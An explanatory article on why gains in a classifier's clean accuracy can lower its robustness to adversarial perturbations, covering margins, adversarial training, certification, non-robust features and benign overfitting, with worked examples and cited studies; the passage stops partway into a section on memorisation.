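# The trade-off between clean accuracy and adversarial vulnerability in learned systems

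## Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and margin

A machine-learning system learns a task from examples. Given many photographs labeled "cat" or "dog", a training procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers, called parameters, until the system labels most of the photographs correctly. Developers then test the classifier on photographs not used in training and usually measure its quality by the share it labels correctly.

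Clean accuracy measures how often a classifier is right on inputs that nobody has altered to fool it. An attacker can alter a correctly classified photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference, and still make the classifier get it wrong. Clean accuracy and resistance to such attacks are separate properties, and a change that improves one can damage the other. When developers add inputs, enlarge the model or train it on harder examples, they cannot infer from a rise in clean accuracy whether resistance to attack has improved or worsened.

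### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines adversarial examples as inputs designed specifically to make a machine-learning system produce wrong outputs. An attack is untargeted if any wrong output will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. For a malware detector, the only error that matters may be classifying a harmful program as harmless.

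An attacker without limits could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and "dog" would then be the right answer. Researchers therefore fix a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make. The input x is a list of numbers, such as pixel values, and δ is the list of changes to those numbers. The attacker submits x + δ, and the size of δ must not exceed ε.

Two definitions of the size of δ are common. The ℓ2 norm is its straight-line length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any entry. A change of (3, −4) has ℓ2 size 5 and ℓ∞ size 4. An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel by up to ε. An ℓ2 budget limits the total change, which the attacker can spread over the image or concentrate on a few pixels. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, a common ℓ∞ budget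 is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between the lowest and highest values of a colour channel.

These budgets are conventions. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, knew of no published reasons for the usual values. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers rarely keep their changes within a norm bound. A malware writer, for example, cares only that the altered program still works. They defend the convention by arguing that a system that fails against an attacker limited in this way will almost certainly fail against one with fewer limits. The convention also assumes that no change within the budget alters the correct label.

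### Two accuracies and a success rate

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a system gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it gets right under every change within the budget. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) defines both this way. Robust accuracy is a worst-case measure, because an input counts as wrong if even one δ within the budget causes an error. Leaving the input unchanged is also within the budget, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

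Many papers report an attack success rate instead of robust accuracy. Jung and Szyller (2026) explain in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* that robust accuracy is calculated over the full test set, while the attack success rate is calculated only over inputs the system got right before the attack. The two add up to 100% only for a system with perfect clean accuracy.

### Margin

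The margin of an input is its distance, in the chosen norm, to the decision boundary, which is the set of points where the system's answer changes. If the system gets an input right and the margin is larger than ε, no permitted attack on it can succeed.

For a linear classifier anyone can work out the margin by hand. Such a classifier multiplies each of the n input numbers by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and takes its answer from the sign of the total, w·x + b. Suppose this score is positive and an ℓ∞ attacker wants to push it down to zero. Changing the i-th input number by δᵢ changes the score by wᵢδᵢ. Since δᵢ lies between −ε and ε, the most that this one number can take off the score is ε|wᵢ|, which the attacker achieves by lowering the number where the weight is positive and raising it where the weight is negative. Each input number has its own allowance, so the losses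 simply add up to ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). The answer is on the point of changing when this sum equals the score. Solving for ε gives the margin:

margin = |w·x + b| / (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Suppose a linear classifier has weights of 2, −1 and 1 and gives an input a score of 0.8. The absolute weights sum to 4, so the margin is 0.8 / 4 = 0.2. Changing each of the three input values by 0.2 in the harmful direction lowers the score by 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.8, to zero.

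Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, derive the same formula geometrically. They expand a cube around x until it touches the flat decision boundary, and the first contact always includes a corner. For an ℓ2 attacker, a ball replaces the cube, and the denominator becomes the ℓ2 norm of the weights. In the example, that norm is √6 (about 2.45), which gives a margin of about 0.33. Risse and colleagues cover all such norms at once with Hölder's inequality, which limits the change in score to at most the norm of δ times the dual norm of w.

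An input with a high score can still be close to the boundary, because the distance also depends on the weights. (Some authors use "margin" for the score itself, or for one class's lead over another, rather than for this distance.) For a neural network, the boundary is curved, so the formula holds only approximately and close to the input. The weights are replaced by the gradient, which lists how fast the score changes as each input number changes. Jung and Szyller use this approximation to pick out training examples that are probably near a boundary. They take the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class and subtract ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries.

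Ordinary testing can miss narrow margins, even when it includes random noise. Franceschi and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier with typical weights and n input numbers, random noise must be larger than the margin by a factor of order √n to have a fair chance of changing the answer. With 10,000 input numbers, that factor is around 100, ignoring constants. Random noise moves some of the numbers in the harmful direction and others in the helpful one, so most of the effect cancels out, whereas an attacker moves them all in the harmful direction.

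Robust accuracy at one budget also leaves out the rest of the distribution of margins. Risse and colleagues construct two classifiers that both separate a small data set perfectly. At budget ε, the first has a robust error of 50% and the second has 0%. At 2ε, the first is still at 50%, but the second is at 100%. The more robust classifier therefore depends on the budget, so they recommend plotting robust error across all budgets.

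### How robust error splits

With margins in hand, robust error (100% minus robust accuracy) comes apart into two pieces. An input counts as an error under attack either because the system gets it wrong already, or because the system gets it right but a wrong answer lies within ε. Inputs of the latter sort are low-margin points, and their share of all inputs is the boundary error. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, state the result as an identity:

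robust error = clean error + boundary error

It holds exactly, for any classifier and any budget, because no input can be both misclassified and classified correctly with a low margin. Here is an invented example of a classifier tested on 1,000 inputs before and after a change.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong without any attack (clean error) | 80 (8%) | 40 (4%) |
| Right, but within ε of a wrong answer (boundary error) | 100 (10%) | 200 (20%) |
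| Right under every permitted change (robust accuracy) | 820 (82%) | 760 (76%) |
| Clean accuracy | 92% | 96% |
| Success rate of a perfect attack | 10.9% | 20.8% |

The change halved the clean error but lowered robust accuracy by six points, because boundary error rose by ten points while clean error fell by only four. The newly correct answers cannot have caused that fall, because if the change had only turned 40 wrong answers into fragile correct ones, boundary error would have risen to 14% and robust accuracy would have stayed at 82%. At least 60 inputs that were previously safe from the attacker must have become vulnerable. In the hypothetical case, the attack success rate would still have risen from 10.9% to 14.6%, with no loss of robust accuracy. Reporting only robust accuracy or only the attack success rate can therefore mislead in either direction.

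Zhang and colleagues also construct an extreme case. They divide a line into stripes of width ε and alternate the correct label from stripe to stripe. A classifier that follows the stripes has no clean error, but its robust error is 100% because every point lies within ε of the next stripe. A classifier that predicts "positive" everywhere has a clean error of 50%, and its robust error is also 50% because its prediction never changes. Clean and robust accuracy conflict here because the example breaks the usual assumption that perturbations within the budget preserve the correct label. An attacker who moves a point into the next stripe changes its correct label too.

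### Hypothesis space and primitives

A system's margins depend partly on its hypothesis space, the set of all functions that the learning method can return. *Machine Learning for Quantum Computing Specialists* (2024) uses the example of predicting a company's turnover from its number of employees. If the engineer settles on linear functions, the method can return a line with any slope and starting value, but never a curve. Polynomials would be a different space. In the formal treatment of *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2011), a hypothesis space is a set of functions from inputs to outputs, such as a class of neural networks.

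Primitives are the basic elements that a method combines into hypotheses. A spam filter that weighs the counts of ten words has ten primitives, and adding the count of an eleventh word would add a primitive. In other systems, a primitive can be a type of network layer or a tool that a software agent can call.

Adding a primitive usually enlarges the hypothesis space without removing anything from it. The filter with eleven words can still behave exactly like the old one if the new word has a weight of zero, and an attacker then gains nothing by tampering with that word. So the best robust accuracy available in the larger space is at least as high as before. But ordinary training may still pick a less robust function, because it compares candidates only by their results on unaltered examples.

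### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the comparison. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

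The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the permitted change that most increases the loss while the model is held fixed. The outer minimisation is training, which adjusts the parameters to keep the loss low even under that change. In practice the two alternate batch by batch. The procedure perturbs each example against the current model, then updates the parameters on the perturbed examples with their original labels. Each update needs new perturbations because those computed for earlier parameters are of little use against the current ones. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, count this extra computation among the method's drawbacks, along with a possible need for more data and, often, a loss of clean accuracy.

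The standard tool for the inner step is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It computes how the loss responds to each input number, moves every number a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the result back inside the budget if it has left, and repeats. For a linear classifier under an ℓ∞ budget, one step of full size ε reaches the worst case, which is the corner of the cube from the margin derivation. For a neural network, PGD finds a bad perturbation, but not necessarily the worst one. If the loss were small for every permitted δ, no permitted attack could succeed, but training minimizes the loss only on the perturbations that PGD finds.

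Zhang and colleagues derive a variant of adversarial training, TRADES, from their decomposition. Its loss has one term for mistakes on unaltered inputs and another for the difference between the model's output on an input and on its perturbed version. A tuning parameter sets the balance between the terms, so a developer can accept a higher clean error to get a lower boundary error, or the reverse.

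### Attacking a model and certifying it

The linear formula gives the exact margin of every input, and therefore the exact robust accuracy. For neural networks, *RobustBlack* (2024) notes that computing exact robust accuracy under norm budgets is NP-hard even with a single layer, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases. Testers instead compute upper or lower bounds on the true value.

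Robust accuracy measured by an attack is an upper bound on the true figure. A successful attack gives the tester a perturbation that proves the model is vulnerable on that input. When an attack fails, there may be no such perturbation, or the search may have missed it. A stronger attack can therefore only lower the bound. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the asymmetry between an attacker, who has to find one attack that works, and a defender, who has to show that no attack can succeed.

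Testers use certificates to put a lower bound on robust accuracy. A certificate is a proof that the network's answer for a particular input stays the same under every permitted change. One family of methods computes, layer by layer, the whole range of values that the network could produce within the budget, and checks that the correct class scores highest throughout that range. These ranges are usually wider than the true ones, so some robust inputs get no certificate. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports certified accuracy as the lower bound and accuracy under attack as the upper bound. If certificates cover 60% of the test inputs and the network still classifies 82% correctly under the best attack, robust accuracy is between 60% and 82%. The guarantee doesn't extend to inputs outside the set that the testers checked,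 a limit that Carlini and colleagues stress.

Jung and Szyller point out that a single counterexample within the certified distance refutes a certificate, but one more adversarial example does not refute a robust accuracy of 82%, because that figure already allows for failures on 18% of inputs. A better attack does undermine an attack-based figure. The better attack is usually adaptive, meaning that the tester designs it for the particular system with full knowledge of its defences.

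Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to a coarse scale before classification. Most tiny changes to a pixel then have no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. The attack fails on many inputs, although the adversarial examples may all still exist. A tester who knows about the rounding can keep it when running the classifier and ignore it when computing the gradient, since the rounded image is close to the original. Athalye and colleagues developed this technique for such defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) argue that nobody can automate the work of adapting attacks to defences, because each defence requires its own choice of what to attack and which loss to maximise. By the same reasoning, an attack tuned to one version of a model may be a poor test of the next.

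Standard attack suites remain useful for comparing many models on equal terms. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, runs a fixed ensemble of attacks called AutoAttack on every entry. It also accepts adaptive attacks from outsiders for models whose robustness AutoAttack may have overestimated.

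## A linear classifier that gains many weak features

Adding informative features to a classifier can bring its clean accuracy close to 100% while its robust accuracy falls close to zero. Tsipras and colleagues devised a task in which both effects can be shown with simple arithmetic. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 numerical features. The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d features are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is a small positive number.

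In an example with p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a classifier that answers with the sign of x₁ is right 95% of the time. Each of the other features averages +0.03 for one label and −0.03 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1, so the sign of any one of them matches the label only 51.2% of the time.

### Averaging the weak features

Averaging d independent features keeps the mean at ηy but shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 1/√d. With 10,000 features it is 0.01, so the average typically lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. Writing Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, the classifier that answers with the sign of the average has

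clean accuracy = Φ(η√d) = Φ(3) ≈ 99.87%

An ℓ∞ attacker can move every weak feature by ε against the label. The average then moves by the full ε as well, which gives

robust accuracy = Φ((η − ε)√d)

At ε = 0.06, accuracy under attack is Φ(−3), or about 0.13%. It is already down to 50% at ε = 0.03. A change of 0.06 in any single feature is small compared with that feature's noise. The classifier that uses only x₁ stays at 95% accuracy with or without the attack, because the attacker would have to move x₁ by 1 to reach zero.

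The margin formula leads to the same conclusion. In both classifiers the absolute weights sum to 1 (one weight of 1, or 10,000 weights of 1/10,000), so the margin equals the absolute value of the score. This value is always 1 for the first classifier and typically about 0.03 for the second.

A developer would normally use both kinds of feature. The most accurate rule for this task multiplies x₁ by ln(p/(1 − p)), which is about 2.94, multiplies each weak feature by 2η = 0.06, and answers with the sign of the sum. Working out its accuracy for growing numbers of weak features, against an attacker with ε = 0.06, gives these figures:

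| Weak features | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 95.8% | 66% |
| 2,500 | 97.9% | 27% |
| 5,000 | 99.4% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 0.5% |

The first thousand weak features raise clean accuracy by less than one point but lower robust accuracy by 29 points. With these features added, the score in favour of the correct label averages about 4.7 when x₁ is right, and the attacker can reduce it by 3.8. Ordinary variation in the weak features is often enough to cancel the remaining margin of about 0.9.

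A linear classifier could still use x₁ alone at every row of the table, but ordinary training does not choose that rule. Tsipras and colleagues prove this for the support vector machine, a standard method of fitting linear classifiers. If η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975, the method returns a classifier with clean accuracy above 99% and robust accuracy below 1% at ε = 2η. Adversarial training on the same task returns a classifier that ignores the weak features and has accuracy p on both measures. It ignores them because a weak feature with weight w contributes ηw to the correct side on average, but the attacker can remove 2ηw, which makes the feature a net loss under attack.

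### A limit on every classifier

No cleverer classifier can keep both accuracies high on this task. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then robust accuracy against an ℓ∞ attacker with ε ≥ 2η is at most

pδ / (1 − p)

The proof needs only one attack, in which the attacker subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature and leaves x₁ unchanged. This shifts the mean of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy, so the weak features have exactly the distribution they would have under the opposite label.

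Let A be the classifier's error rate on clean examples where x₁ matches the label, and B its error rate on clean examples where x₁ is misleading. Those two groups make up shares p and 1 − p of the data, so

clean error = pA + (1 − p)B

Suppose the attacker alters an example whose label and x₁ are both +1. Its weak features now look like those of a −1 example. Nothing distinguishes it from a clean −1 example with a misleading x₁. The answer +1 is right for the attacked example and wrong for its clean double, so, averaged over the two labels, the classifier is right on such attacked examples exactly as often as it errs on the doubles, with probability B. If x₁ was misleading to begin with, the attacked example looks like a clean one in which all the features agree on the opposite label, and the classifier is right with probability A. Hence

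accuracy under this attack = pB + (1 − p)A

Multiplying the clean error by p/(1 − p) gives pB + p²A/(1 − p). Since p is at least one half, this product is at least as large as the accuracy under attack, which proves the theorem.

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the limit is 95%, and the classifier that uses only x₁ reaches it. The limit falls so quickly as clean accuracy rises because x₁ is rarely misleading in clean data. Trusting x₁ when it disagrees with the weak features is a mistake on only 5% of clean examples but correct on 95% of attacked ones.

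The proof covers every function from inputs to labels, including one chosen with complete knowledge of the distribution, so neither a larger network nor unlimited data can raise the limit. In other tasks a richer classifier does escape the conflict, but here it is unavoidable because the only robust feature, x₁, is wrong 5% of the time. If p were 1, x₁ alone would give perfect clean and adversarial accuracy.

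The theorem assumes that an attack leaves an example's correct label unchanged. Someone who knew the distribution, but not whether an example had been attacked, should answer −1 on seeing x₁ = +1 and a weak-feature average of −0.03. Under the theorem's assumption, that answer is an error because the example was labeled +1 before the attack. As with the stripes of Zhang and colleagues, the attack budget is large enough to move an input into a region where most clean data have the other label. For images, the assumption comes from human judgment, since a viewer still sees a dog after faint noise is added to a picture of one.

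A similar conflict appears even when the data does not consist of one strong feature and thousands of weak ones. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) studies tasks in which each class has a Gaussian distribution and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget. When the features are independent, the most accurate classifier weights each one by its mean divided by its variance. The most robust classifier uses the same formula but first adds to every variance a constant that grows with the budget.

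Suppose one feature has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and another has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.1. They predict the label equally well, but a much smaller change reverses the second. The most accurate classifier gives the second feature 10 times the weight of the first and gets 92% clean accuracy. An attacker with a budget of 0.51 reduces that to about 1%. The most robust classifier for that budget gives the first feature about 5 times the weight of the second, and gets 85% clean and 69% robust accuracy. Kumano studies transformers that learn such tasks from examples in a prompt. Even with unlimited data, adversarial training can lower their clean accuracy, and ordinary training doesn't achieve the best possible robustness.

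### Adding pixels in order of usefulness

Results from Gaussian models do not always hold for photographs. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) describes a Gaussian task in which a classifier reaches perfect clean accuracy even though an attacker has perturbed its training data so heavily that almost all of it is effectively mislabelled. Classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 do not behave this way.

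Tsipras and colleagues looked for their effect in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained linear classifiers to tell fives from sevens using the 784 pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. The ℓ∞ attacker could change each pixel by up to ε = 0.2. They measured each pixel's correlation with the label y as the absolute average of y times the pixel value. By a rough calculation, a pixel helps against this attacker only if its correlation is at least ε. Consistent with this, adversarial training put no weight on pixels whose correlation was below a threshold, whereas ordinary training put weight even on very weakly correlated pixels.

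They then ranked the pixels by correlation and used standard training to fit a series of classifiers to the top-ranked pixels, including more pixels each time. Beyond a certain point, adding pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy, as the model predicts. A classifier that used only a few of the top pixels was more robust than one trained adversarially on all of them.

With all the pixels, ordinary training gave 92.1% clean and 15.0% robust accuracy on test images. The paper lists 70.1% clean and 74.7% robust accuracy for adversarial training, but these figures cannot both be right because robust accuracy never exceeds clean accuracy. The figures for the training images do not have this inconsistency. Ordinary training gave 98.4% clean and 13.7% robust accuracy, and adversarial training gave 94.1% clean and 76.1% robust accuracy.

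Some of the weakest correlations in a finite sample are accidental. A classifier that relies on them becomes more vulnerable without becoming more accurate on new data, a problem closer to that of inputs that carry no information. More data would remove these accidental correlations, but in the experiments of Tsipras and colleagues it did not remove the conflict between clean accuracy and robustness. With few training images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy on MNIST, but as the training set grew, the benefit shrank and then became a loss. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, ordinary training gave 92.2% clean accuracy, while adversarial training gave 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6% at ℓ∞ budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

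### Training on non-robust features alone

Leaving out weak pixels works for digits because a fixed pixel can itself be a useful feature. In photographs the subject's position varies, so a neural network has to build its features out of many pixels, and a developer cannot just list the fragile features and delete them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes an indirect test for whether such fragile features exist.

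"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With y as the label, +1 or −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, and robustly useful if that average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst permitted perturbation for each input. A useful feature is non-robust if the attacker can push the average below zero. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues at ε = 0.06, x₁ is robustly useful because the average of y·x₁ is 0.90 on clean data and 0.84 under attack. Each weak feature is useful but non-robust because its average falls from 0.03 to −0.03.

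The experiment starts with a normally trained classifier. For each training image, the researchers choose a target class and compute a small perturbation that makes this classifier predict that class. They then label the perturbed image with the target class, so a picture of a dog that looks almost unchanged may now be labeled "cat". They train a new classifier from scratch on these images and test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. If the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first classifier, the second should do no better than chance.

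When the target classes were picked at random, the second classifier got 63.3% right on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, compared with 95.3% for a classifier trained on the original images. On Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs sorted into a few broad animal classes, it got 87.9%, compared with 96.6%. In a harder version, every class had a fixed target, so that all the dogs were labeled as cats, for example. A classifier that relied on the visible content of the images would then fit the training labels perfectly but get every test image wrong. The second classifier still got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet.

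Robust and non-robust features overlap in what they predict, so the gap between these figures and ordinary accuracy does not measure how much of a normal classifier's accuracy comes from non-robust features. Non-robust features also do not by themselves make the conflict between accuracy and robustness unavoidable. Ilyas and colleagues describe a task that has such features but still allows a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier, which adversarial training finds and ordinary training misses. They also argue that the word "non-robust" reflects a human standard of similarity. Ordinary training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not a person can see it.

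Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, objected that the perturbations might carry faint traces of the target class's robust features, and that the second classifier could learn from those. He estimated that this leakage could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 points of accuracy with random targets, which is a sizeable share but leaves most of the accuracy. The objection is weaker for fixed targets, because any faint robust features of the target class would have to compete with the plainly visible features of the original class.

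In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-target experiment on five sets of small medical images, including tissue slides, X-rays and ultrasound. They report balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight. Training on non-robust features alone gave 59.2% on the tissue slides, where chance is 11%, and 81.6% on a two-class pneumonia task. Because the targets were random, Goh's objection applies to these results too.

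Their comparison of whole models bears more directly on the trade-off. On the tissue slides, ordinary training reached 88.6% clean accuracy and adversarial training 76.1%. Across the five sets, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by between 2 and 12 points. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the adversarially trained model was still 57.5% accurate on the tissue slides, while no ordinary model on any set exceeded 0.04%. Adversarial training also did better when the researchers degraded the test images with blur, noise, compression and similar faults that no attacker had chosen. On the degraded tissue slides, the ordinary model was 24.9% accurate and the adversarially trained one 45.8%. A hospital whose scanner produces slightly different images could therefore be worse off with the model that has the higher clean accuracy. Of the five sets, only the pneumonia images did not follow this pattern.

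### What kind of features they are

Four years after the original experiment, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned whether patterns that only a label-trained classifier can use should be called features. They trained networks on images whose useful content was non-robust, using three methods that learn without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise two altered copies of one image as the same, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove noise. The researchers then fitted a linear classifier on top of each network and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with ordinary images.

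On CIFAR-10, the worst ratio across the methods was 0.31 for non-robust features and 0.79 for robust ones. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set with 200 classes, the worst ratios were 0.13 and 0.67, although non-robust features still gave 0.65 with ordinary labelled training. The direction of transfer made little difference. Non-robust features from a contrastive network gave 60% accuracy when another contrastive network learned from them and 19% when a label-trained one did. Li and colleagues conclude that these features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning, like a meaningless mark planted in the training images of one class.

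This is a good reason to doubt that non-robust features capture anything essential about dogs or cats, but it weakens the explanation of the trade-off less. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, a weak feature only needs to predict the label on clean data and reverse under attack. A shortcut that helps label-trained classifiers on unseen photographs meets both conditions, and most classifiers in this literature learn from labels.

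The account also doesn't cover adversarial examples that exploit no feature at all. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that fool one network but not others, and from which a new classifier learns nothing useful. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimated how common they are by training four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and measuring how much each successful perturbation changed the copies' combined output. If the change was less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes, the perturbation probably exploited a flaw specific to the attacked network.

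For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, 64% of successful attacks were of this sort at a budget of 1/255, 40% at 3/255 and only 0.2% at 8/255. So at 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, nearly all successful attacks on ordinary networks worked through features that independently trained networks share. The team also repeated the original relabelling experiment and got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed targets. The fixed-target result was ten points lower than in 2019.

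The weakest part of the 2019 paper has turned out to be its converse experiment, in which Ilyas and colleagues built a training set meant to contain only robust features. They altered images until they matched the internal responses of an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on that set produced a fairly robust classifier, which suggested that filtering the data could replace adversarial training. When Li and colleagues attacked such a classifier with AutoAttack at 4/255, it classified about 12% of images correctly. Crawford and colleagues measured 42% accuracy at 3/255 but 2% at 8/255, where the adversarially trained network scored 62%. They found that the classifier had gone back to using non-robust features, apparently because robust features are partly made of non-robust ones.

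Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, place the cause inside the network instead of the data. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping directions, which is called superposition. On ordinary inputs, few features are active at once, so the overlaps cause little trouble. An attacker can slightly activate many unrelated features so that their overlaps add up to a large false signal in the feature under attack. Small effects add up here as they do with the 10,000 weak features, but the features the attacker activates need not predict the label.

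In small networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units, more superposition generally brought more vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Indirect measurements on ResNet18, a standard image network, also suggested less superposition after adversarial training. Gorton and Lewis cannot change superposition directly in a network of that size, so they cannot show that it causes the vulnerability there. They explain the relabelling experiment by supposing that the perturbations contain mixtures of useful features that interfere with one another. On their account, adversarial training should also reduce clean accuracy, because a network with less superposition has room for fewer features. That loss would come from the network's limited capacity, whereas the limit that Tsipras and colleagues proved applies to a network of any size.

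## A classifier that learns its hardest and mislabelled examples

A classifier can become more vulnerable just by fitting its training examples more completely. Late in training, a network already classifies most examples correctly, and many of the rest are unusual or mislabelled. Large networks usually go on to fit these too. Fitting every training example exactly, including the mislabelled ones, is called interpolation. It often does little harm to clean accuracy, and researchers then call it benign overfitting.

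If the training set contains a photograph of a cat labelled "dog", a network that fits this example must output "dog" for that photograph and, because its output changes gradually, for images in a small region around it. Few test images fall inside this region, but an attacker can push any correctly classified cat image within ε of the region into it, so all such images are low-margin points.

In an invented example, a classifier has 100 such regions, each holding 0.001% of test inputs. Together they add 0.1 percentage points of clean error. If 0.3% of test inputs lie within ε of each region, and these neighbourhoods do not overlap, 30% of test inputs become attackable.

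Each neighbourhood here holds 300 times as many inputs as the region inside it, but the region need not be tiny if the inputs have many dimensions. If the data are spread evenly and the region is a ball of radius r, its neighbourhood is a ball of radius r + ε, which holds ((r + ε)/r)ᵈ times as many inputs in d dimensions. A ratio of 300 requires a radius of about ε/16 in two dimensions, but a radius of about 1.3ε is small enough in ten.

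### When fitted noise guarantees vulnerability

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, give conditions under which every interpolating classifier is vulnerable, whatever its design. Suppose K balls of radius ρ together contain a share c₁ of the data. Each ball contains inputs of one class only, and at least a share c₂/K of the data. Random errors flip each training label with probability η. If the number of training examples m satisfies

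m ≥ (K / ηc₂) · ln(K/δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, any classifier that fits all the noisy labels has a robust error of at least c₁ against an attacker with budget 2ρ.

A random training example lands in a given ball and gets a wrong label with probability at least ηc₂/K. The chance that none of the m examples does so is at most exp(−ηc₂m/K), and the condition on m makes this no larger than δ/K. Over all K balls, the chance that any ball lacks a mislabelled example is at most δ. Any two points in a ball are at most 2ρ apart, so the attacker can reach a mislabelled example from any input in the same ball. The classifier gives the wrong answer there because it has fitted the example's wrong label.

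If 100 separate balls each hold 0.9% of the data, the noise rate is 1% and δ = 0.05, about 84,500 training examples, some 845 of them mislabelled, are enough to push robust accuracy down to 10% or less. Clean accuracy need not fall, because a classifier could follow the true labels everywhere except at the mislabelled points, which new inputs almost never match exactly.

Sanyal and colleagues tested the idea on a toy task. They made 4,000 training examples by adding random pixel noise to one picture of a 0 and one picture of a 1, then flipped some of the labels. When the pixel noise was weak, the copies were so alike that the network could not fit the wrong labels, and it stayed accurate with and without an attack. When the pixel noise was strong, the network fitted all the wrong labels. For a range of label-noise rates, its clean error then stayed close to zero while its error under attack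 rose sharply. Most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training examples in the network's internal representation. The network also learned the wrong labels late, which helps explain why stopping training early can protect a model.

On the full MNIST set, randomising more labels likewise raised the error under attack much faster than the clean error. In one run the researchers gave random labels to 15% of the training images, or about 9,000. Ordinary training fitted every label, while adversarial training missed 997, 994 of which were random. The researchers take this as a sign that adversarial training avoids memorising noise, but the adversarially trained network still learned most of the random labels.

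The same mechanism operates in regression, where a system predicts a number. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) studies systems that reproduce noisy training values exactly or nearly exactly. An attacker can move an input to whichever training point within reach has the largest noise, and the system then predicts that point's noisy value. If n is the number of training points, r the attacker's budget and d the number of inputs, about nrᵈ training points lie within reach, ignoring constants. While this number is small, the extra error is proportional to it. Once it reaches about one, the error under attack no longer shrinks towards zero, even for the best possible interpolating method.

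More data can therefore make an interpolating system worse, which Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size. In a simulation with one input variable and an attack budget of 0.1, they increased the training set from 80 points to 300. Under attack, the squared error of a standard smoothing method fell from 0.191 to 0.121, while that of an interpolating method rose from 1.233 to 2.246, even though the interpolating method is in theory among the best possible on clean inputs.

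They also trained a neural network to predict the fuel economy of cars from weight and horsepower. Between the 30th and the 1,000th pass through the data, its clean error on unseen cars rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681. Its error under attack more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042. There was no trade-off in this case, since stopping early would have reduced both errors.

### Why rare examples are worth fitting

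Stopping early can make a classifier worse, because some of the odd examples are useful. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains why a learner may need to memorise them. He measures the memorisation of a training example as the probability that the trained model gives the example's label when the example is in the training set, minus that probability when it is left out. A high value means the rest of the data do not reveal the label.

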